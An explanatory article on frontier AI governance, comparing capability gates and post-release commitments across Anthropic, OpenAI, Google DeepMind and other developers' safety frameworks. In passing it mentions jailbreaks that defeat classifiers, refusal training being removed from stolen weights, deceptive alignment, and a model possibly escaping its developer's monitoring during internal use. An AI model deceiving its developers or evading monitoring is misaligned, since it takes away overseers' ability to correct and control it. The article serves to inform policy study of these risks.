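# Capability gates before deployment and safety commitments after it in frontier AI governance

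## How capability gates and post-deployment commitments work

A capability gate is a rule, set in advance, that stops a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) from training, using or releasing a model unless tests show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that adequate safeguards are in place. A post-deployment commitment is a developer's promise about what it will do once people are using the model, such as watching for misuse or cutting off access when something goes wrong. Both apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and both target a narrow class of very large harms, such as those from mass-casualty weapons or attacks on essential computer systems.

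Most gates are voluntary. AI companies began writing them into published policies, called safety frameworks, in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a common outline from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies, governments and researchers still disagree about how much of this a developer must settle before a dangerous capability exists.

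### The life of a frontier model, and four places for a gate

Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer commits much of that money before there is a model to examine. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. In post-training, the developer refines the model with human feedback, automatic checks and specialised data.

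Staff may start using the model inside the company at this point, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders get access later, often starting with a small group of trusted users and then the general public, through a website or a programming interface that keeps the model on machines the company controls. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

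The earliest gate can come before training. The planned model does not exist yet, so developers have to work from weaker ones. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers study models from previous training runs and small experimental models to forecast what the planned run will produce. A worrying forecast would lead them to delay the run, change the data or the method, or train a smaller model. The paper also advises companies not to promise customers or investors a certain model by a certain date, so that they remain free to change course.

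During training, a developer can test intermediate versions of the model at regular intervals and pause the run if a result is bad. One reason to pause before any customer can use the model is the risk of theft. The evaluation nonprofit METR points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that merely possessing a model with hazardous capabilities creates risk if outsiders can steal its weights. The sixteen companies promised to assess risk before and during training only "as appropriate", and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) tries to specify what that means. The information it lists for disclosure includes the location and ownership of the computing clusters, the security steps taken, and the number of weeks that internal and external testers will have.

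A gate before internal use covers the period when a model may already be writing the company's software or helping with its research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a frontier model or use it extensively in-house.

The most familiar gate comes before release, when the model's exposure to the outside world increases sharply. A developer can widen access in steps as evidence of safety accumulates, as Shevlane and colleagues describe. Publishing the weights requires a separate decision, even after a smooth public release, because every safeguard that runs on the company's own machines stops working for people who run the model on theirs.

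### What a gate measures

Gates rest mainly on capability, which is what a model can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines propensity as what a model tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines capability more exactly, as what a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score zero on a test of weapons knowledge and still have the knowledge.

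Refusal is a fragile propensity. Users can often get round it with a clever prompt, and anyone holding the weights can train it away without removing the underlying ability. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest a rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or its own behaviour goes wrong. Developers consider propensities later, when they judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Similarly, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides companies in complying with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to define their risk tiers by capability and allows them to add propensities.

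*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels in these policies as a proxy for risk. The proxy is incomplete because a test of a model's biological knowledge, for example, doesn't measure how many people want to build a weapon or how easily they could buy the materials.

### The parts of a gate

Designing a gate starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. The threat model specifies who would do the harm, what they lack today, and what the AI model would supply. The three threat models METR found most often in company policies were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

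The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model, describing the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. The description usually needs a baseline. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. A baseline that moved forward every year would be much weaker, since each new model might add little to the last one while several together added a great deal. The wording can also be ambiguous. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable observers could differ on what "meaningfully improved assistance" means, in which case they could disagree about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

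Evaluation often comes in two rounds. Testers first run quick automated tests, and if these can't show that the model is clearly too weak to be a concern, specialists run longer studies. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They use a version without refusal training, give it tools, fine-tune it for the task, and put in as much effort as a realistic attacker could. OpenAI treats the result of even a thorough evaluation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better elicitation technique.

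That is one reason to repeat the tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full new evaluation after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Several policies also include a safety buffer, which means the developer acts when a test suggests that the threshold is near, leaving room for some further scaling before the model becomes dangerous. One of the main disputes is whether tests give warning in time, even with a buffer.

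Two kinds of safeguards are required. Deployment safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help from the model, and security measures keep thieves from stealing the weights. A developer needs both because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals the model learned in training. Companies test the deployment safeguards by red-teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to get past them.

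Under the voluntary frameworks, the company that would profit from a release generally decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the risk anyway. Shevlane and colleagues imagined that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs.

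A gate also needs a stated consequence for failure. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if deployment protections are inadequate and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if security is inadequate. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were adequate, the company would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one, or delete the weights if security was the problem.

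### What developers do after release

Shevlane and colleagues give two reasons to keep evaluating a model after release. Users find applications and prompts that nobody foresaw, and developers continue to change the model, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools.

The basic measure is monitoring, in which the developer checks how the model is used for signs of abuse and closes the accounts of malicious users. Classifiers act faster. These separate filters, often AI models themselves, check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks still defeat them. Monitoring can also get in the way of legitimate safety research, and a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces is hard to spot.

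Companies patch gaps in their safeguards as they are discovered. A company may pay outsiders a bounty for reporting a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and then adjust the classifier or retrain the model. Through incident reporting, companies tell other developers or the authorities about actual harm. As a last resort, a company can cut off one user, disable one feature, or withdraw access for everyone.

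Nearly all of this depends on the weights staying on machines the developer controls. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

### Two meanings of "post-deployment commitment"

People use the term for two different things. It can mean a measure that operates after release, such as a classifier, which the company may have promised years earlier. It can also mean a promise that the company makes, or rewrites, only once the capability in question exists. "After-the-fact commitment" is a clearer name for a promise of that kind, and it can arise before any release, for instance when a company finds an unexpected ability in a model that only its own staff are using. The date of a promise and the date at which a measure operates vary independently:

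| | Measure operates before release | Measure operates after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise made before the capability exists** | The company will hold back any model from which red-teamers can extract weapons advice | The company will run classifiers and patch jailbreaks on any model above the threshold |
| **Promise made once the capability exists** | The company sees alarming results and decides to delay a finished model | The company adds monitoring after users discover a dangerous application |

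A change at Anthropic shows why the date of a commitment matters. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates the steps it expects to take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to taking alone. The revision came before Anthropic's models had reached some of the capabilities it covers, but after the company had put protections in place against helping with known chemical and biological weapons.

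*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies make up for late promises by acting as if they had written their conditions several years ago. It gives the example of a hypothetical 2020 rule that would halt development when models showed deceptive behaviour, and concludes that companies should now pause. But nobody can know which conditions companies would have accepted in 2020, so the argument will persuade only people who already agree with the hypothetical rule.

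Disputes in this field follow the same distinction. Some concern when measures operate, including what a developer can still control once a capability exists, given that weights can be stolen or published and internal use carries risks. Others concern when and how firmly a company binds itself, including whether companies keep burdensome promises and whether one company can hold back while its rivals continue. The reliability of tests affects both, because if tests miss a capability, the gate will not be triggered and the company cannot choose the right filters. Law can also affect both, by setting duties in advance and requiring checks before and after release.

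### A worked example: advice on biological weapons

Many gates are if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the fullest illustration. It is a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea.

The threat is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights.

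Suppose a company has a new model ready and first tests it with written questions on biology. A poor score would be good evidence that the model could not replace an expert adviser, and testing could stop there. This model scores well. Answering the questions is much easier than making a weapon, so the score does not show that the model is dangerous, but the company cannot use this test to rule out the danger.

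The company cannot have novices try to build a real weapon, so it recruits two groups of novices for laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in organism and gives only one group the model. The group with the model does clearly better but does not complete every step. Because its policy includes a buffer, the company treats the threshold as reached. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies faced similar uncertainty in 2025 and added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

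The "then" half of the commitment now applies. The company secures the weights, trains the model to refuse, and adds classifiers. Red-teamers find a jailbreak within days, so the company can't release the model yet. After it rebuilds the classifier, the red-teamers try again and fail to find a jailbreak. The chief executive then approves release through the company's own servers, to vetted users first. The company still can't publish the weights, because it could then no longer meet the condition on deployment. Some weeks later, an outsider reports a new jailbreak, and the company patches it. If it had been unable to, it would have had to take the model down or replace it with a weaker one.

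The gate in this example opened because of measures that operate after release, and real policies also combine gates with such measures. For its threshold on help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers, special access for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The company also says it cannot guarantee that these measures will work against attackers who keep adapting. A sound release decision can therefore become unsound later, and the developer would learn of this only through the monitoring it had put in place.

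## The voluntary safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

AI companies made joint safety promises before any of them had a capability gate. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from several leading developers. Anthropic (2023), one of the signatories, says the commitments overlapped with its usual release practices at the time, such as publishing a description of each model's abilities and limits, enforcing a usage policy, and giving outsiders a way to report dangerous outputs. Some companies also agreed to test whether their models could replicate themselves. None of these promises required a developer to delay the release of a model that did badly in testing.

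### METR's proposal

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that developers specify what level of capability they can handle safely with their current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable. "Scaling" here includes better prompting, tools and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs.

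According to METR, a good policy has five components. The developer states which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe (limits) and what protections it needs in the meantime (protections). It says how it will detect early warning signs (evaluation) and whether it is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind (response). It also explains how outsiders can check that it is following the policy and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way (accountability).

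METR gave the example of a model that could help with biological weapons. A developer that could not block such help would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. A developer that could not protect the model's weights would have to avoid building more models with the same ability. For some imaginable capabilities, such as automating AI research, adequate protections might be so far off that a policy could require an indefinite pause.

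METR hoped that halting development only if tests found a danger would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It acknowledged that this compromise depended on the tests being accurate enough. It warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

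Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the proposal, later wrote that it had three aims. The first was that a company that had publicly tied a capability to a safeguard would work hard to have the safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was that companies would try out practices that regulators might later adopt. The third was that developers and outsiders would build more shared knowledge of which capabilities were dangerous and what could be done about them. Karnofsky added that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wrote this in 2026, after leading a rewrite of Anthropic's policy that loosened its pause commitments, and pausing is more prominent in the 2023 proposal than in his summary. Still, METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

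The proposal also contained an escape clause. METR worried that if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones continued at full speed, the world could be no safer or even at greater risk. It therefore suggested that a developer might keep scaling past its own limits if it believed other developers posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

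### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written with advice from ARC Evals, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks,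 or if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a set of tasks that tested early skills for self-replication.

A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training budget could bring it to that level. Anthropic noted that removing trained refusals would almost certainly cost less than this, so training a model to refuse could not keep it below the threshold.

The policy set two gates for ASL-3 models. Containment measures, chiefly security against theft, had to be in place before Anthropic trained such a model, and deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used one, inside or outside the company. The deployment measures had to withstand world-class experts spending at least dozens of hours on each topic trying to extract dangerous help. Anthropic said that following the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of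 new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a positive result while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger. If a model only just avoided triggering the warning at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next test and still have room to grow about 1.5 times more before reaching the danger. This arithmetic holds only if Anthropic can place the warning at the right distance from the danger.

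If a test triggered a warning and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. It could resume once it had either put the next level's containment measures in place or shown that the test was too conservative, written a better one and updated the policy. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

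In 2023, Anthropic made specific commitments for only one level ahead and left ASL-4 undefined. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and to define each later level in the same way, because it thought safety measures written years in advance would become outdated.

Under its first policy, Anthropic would not treat a model as less dangerous because other companies' models posed the same risk, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

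### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the basic promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. However, "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. The thresholds initially covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and automation of AI research. Self-replication became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed that the abilities it had described would require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a subject for continuing study, without a threshold.

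The research threshold shows how much a precise figure can depend on estimates. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which the company defined as two years' worth of scaling in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for additional computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informally estimated 3 for improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 squared, or roughly 1,000.

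Version 2.0 made the gate stricter in one respect. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. However, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Outsiders therefore lost a fixed standard for checking the company's judgement.

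Anthropic lengthened the testing interval for improvements after training from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions of how large a margin was needed. Instead, it now made informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

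In a footnote, Anthropic made the exception for competitors much broader. It might now lower its own requirements if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The first version had allowed this only in situations such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. The new exception was closer to METR's escape clause, although Anthropic did not promise to exhaust other options first.

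Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and split the research threshold in two. It also ended the commitment to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities did not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

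Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 14 May 2025, the month the company first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The previous text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few capable employees.

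That line of policies ended with version 3.0, the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic's (2026) version history lists three more revisions by the end of May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

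OpenAI rated its o1-preview model as medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That was the highest rating at which the company could release a model.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new route. In biology, helping a novice make a known threat is High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one is Critical. For AI research, Critical includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

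At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for biological and cyber capabilities, safeguards against misuse before external release. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because it might be able to escape OpenAI's monitoring. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The model needs those protections whether or not the company plans to release it.

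OpenAI also set criteria for which capabilities to track. Among other things, the harm a capability could cause must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion focuses the framework on cases where a response after release would come too late. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

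Before the revision, OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk if safeguards brought its score down to medium or lower. Fortune also presented the revision as a retreat from a rule against releasing anything above medium risk, which overstates one part of the change. The exception for competitors is more significant. According to Fortune, OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

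There is also disagreement about how much the revised safeguards require. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misbehaviour during internal use, but objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because, although OpenAI undertakes to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, it chooses the threshold itself, and the chief executive or a delegate may accept whatever risk remains.

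The 2025 version was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing thresholds and designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

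### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause the harm described in each threat model. Version 2.0, in use in March 2025, had one set of levels for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals. By December 2025 the company was using version 3.0, with levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. It had also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers in 2025, the year OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

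The main gate comes before external release. Once a model reaches a capability level for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. For models that reach a capability level for AI research, the same review also applies before large-scale internal use. Monitoring after release can lead the company to revise the safety case and submit it for another review.

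Google DeepMind's framework is less definite than the other two about the consequence of failing. It describes when the company will consider a risk acceptable for further development or deployment, but introduces the conditions with "if, for example". The security of a model's weights, for instance, may be acceptable if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. A developer could meet that condition with poor security if the whole industry's security were poor.

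### The Seoul commitments and the spread of frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended the promise to halt a model with intolerable risks well beyond the three companies described above. But the strength of each signatory's promise depended on the thresholds it then chose for itself.

Four more companies joined the original sixteen. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies from AI developers and compared them. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, and nine had capability thresholds. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and six included both. The table follows METR's classification, and the last column describes the wording of the passages METR quotes.

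| Company | Halts deployment | Halts development | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Firm, but interim measures come first |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Yes | Yes | Firm on development at Critical; leadership decides on deployment |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Yes | Yes | Open-ended examples of acceptable risk |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Firm, but development stops only if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario |
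| G42 | Yes | Yes | Firm: the company "must" restrict or pause |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Firm: it will pause both until it can mitigate the risk |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Firm: it will not deploy without appropriate safeguards |
| Naver | Yes | No | Tentative: "in theory", some systems should not be deployed |
| xAI | Yes | No | Numerical limits on test results |
| Magic | No | Yes | Firm if its tests are not ready; otherwise a pause is the worst case |
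| NVIDIA | No | Yes | General: mechanisms to pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | No halting condition |

A "yes" in the table can refer to very different promises. Microsoft promises to stop development if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk that it identifies under its framework. Meta promises to stop only if a model would make a catastrophic scenario possible in a way nothing else does. If a competitor's model already made the scenario possible, Meta could conclude that its own model did not meet that condition. Meta has a separate rule against releasing models that would significantly help bring about such a scenario without making it possible.

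How firm a rule is also depends on what it measures. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This is the most exact condition in the table, and outsiders could easily tell whether a reported result met it. But the test measures how often the model answers, so a very capable model could pass by refusing. xAI's other limit only requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

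In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eight policies with conditions for halting deployment and seven with conditions for halting development. The version nine months later added only xAI and NVIDIA, so the increase came entirely from xAI's numerical limits and NVIDIA's general reference to pausing.

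## The case for deciding before a capability exists

Every company with a halting condition in METR's comparison wrote that condition itself and can rewrite it. Critics of this arrangement want the decision about when to halt settled earlier and more firmly. They think a company that already has a finished, valuable and possibly dangerous model is badly placed to judge it, and that some of the mistakes it could make then would be permanent. Their argument can be set out in numbered steps, although few of them defend every step.

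1. Some capabilities can do serious harm before a model's release, or so soon after it that any response comes too late.
2. Some releases cannot be undone.
3. Once a model exists, its owner has money, staff and rivals pressing for its use.
4. A developer that can rewrite a threshold after crossing it is not bound by that threshold.
5. Therefore, the decision about a dangerous capability must be fixed before the capability arises.

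### The support for each premise

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives several reasons to expect harm before or soon after release. A model can be stolen or used internally before it is released, and its developer may not know what it can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover capabilities after release. For example, they found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

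The claim that some releases are permanent depends on how cheaply people can copy and run a model. In 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to use, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. That February, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites.

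The third premise is that companies face more pressure to continue once a capability exists. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who helped draft its policy, observes that organisations give up value they might have in future more readily than value they already hold. A company should therefore find it easier to promise to stop before training a model than afterwards, when stopping means giving up a product. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites the fatal Uber self-driving car crash of 2018 as an example from another industry. By its account, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that the car would seem overly cautious next to competitors' vehicles. This single accident shows that competitive pressure can weaken safety measures, but not how often it does.

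The fourth premise is closer to a point of logic, since people who can release themselves from a promise at will are not strictly bound by it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance, finds that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. But "not bound" is a little too strong, because a company that moves a published threshold has to do so in public, and Karnofsky counted on the embarrassment of this when he promoted these policies. The premise holds in full only if the embarrassment harms the company less than holding back the model would.

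### Why the argument needs both technology and incentives

The argument combines two claims about technology (early harm and permanent release) with two about incentives (pressure and rewritten thresholds). Neither pair is enough on its own to establish the conclusion.

Suppose the argument is right about how dangerous the technology is, but the developer is under no pressure and cares only about the public. The developer would still have to act early, by testing during training and securing the weights before anyone could steal them. But it would have no reason to commit to a rule years in advance, because it could decide at each step, when it would have better evidence.

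Suppose the pressure to release a model is intense, but harm builds up slowly and the developer can reverse any release. The developer might well give in and release an unsafe model. Courts, regulators or customers could then force it to withdraw the model and pay for the damage, as happens with many faulty products. The release would do harm, but society could learn from the mistake and correct it.

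A rule needs to be set in advance when a biased decision-maker could make an irreversible mistake. The developer must also be unable to change the rule or its thresholds alone, because setting a rule early does little if the developer can cancel it later.

A rule set in advance can still take effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level on these grounds, because the halt begins only once a model has passed the threshold. A critically dangerous model could therefore already exist without adequate protection. OpenAI would then have to specify the necessary safeguards, but not demonstrate that they are sufficient. The assessment calls for a credible plan to pause before such capabilities appear.

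This argument assumes that someone can describe a dangerous capability well enough to write a rule about it before it exists. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and people debated it about other technologies long before frontier AI.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology most easily in its early stages, when they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's explanation was that the technology has often become part of the economy and society by then (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*,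 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on politics, arguing that a technology acquires supporters who have an interest in its survival and obstruct control.

Advocates of early decisions rely on the dilemma's point about control, but its point about knowledge counts against them, because early rules are written in relative ignorance. Collingridge's own answer was to look for decisions that would be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, who complain that writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, list some of his other recommendations, including keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a society comes to depend on a technology. By Collingridge's standard, a good early decision about a frontier model leaves room to change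 course. Withholding the weights would often do this, and releasing the model in stages might too.

The record since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is difficult but not hopeless. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have often let a technology spread and then dealt with its harms, as when they put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article calls this a success only if the damage does not bring sudden collapse or become irreversible. People who accept the first two premises doubt that frontier AI will meet that condition.

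Nuclear power and civil aviation are closer precedents, because their worst accidents are rare, severe and hard to predict. The article credits their good safety records partly to several built-in layers of protection, and partly to the small number of facilities or standard designs that competent organisations had to control. Frontier AI also has few developers, at least until their models' weights spread. But nuclear and aviation engineers learned much from years of operating stable designs, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose models well.

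### Who would decide, and when

In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 93 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Supporters of such a pause disagree about who should decide whether a capability is dangerous enough, and how early.

Hubinger supports evaluation-gated scaling, in which a developer may build a more capable model only if the results of certain evaluations allow it. In his account of how this could go well, companies first commit to stop at stated capabilities, and governments then turn those commitments into law. Meanwhile, researchers develop a test of whether a developer understands a model well enough to rule out that it is only pretending to share the developer's goals. That test becomes the final gate for any model that might be able to take control from humans. Developers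 that cannot pass it have to stop scaling and work on understanding their models.

Hubinger presents capability gates as a better way to pause AI development. In 2023, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He objected that nobody had a good account of what should end such a pause, whereas a gate specifies the conditions for resuming. He added that people who wanted a permanent stop could campaign for thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

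The fourth premise is a problem for the voluntary stage of Hubinger's plan, since a company could drop its commitment before any law arrived. One commenter returned to the post in early 2025 and judged that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they were reasonably safe, but thought the post's title could be roughly right about policies enforced through international regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

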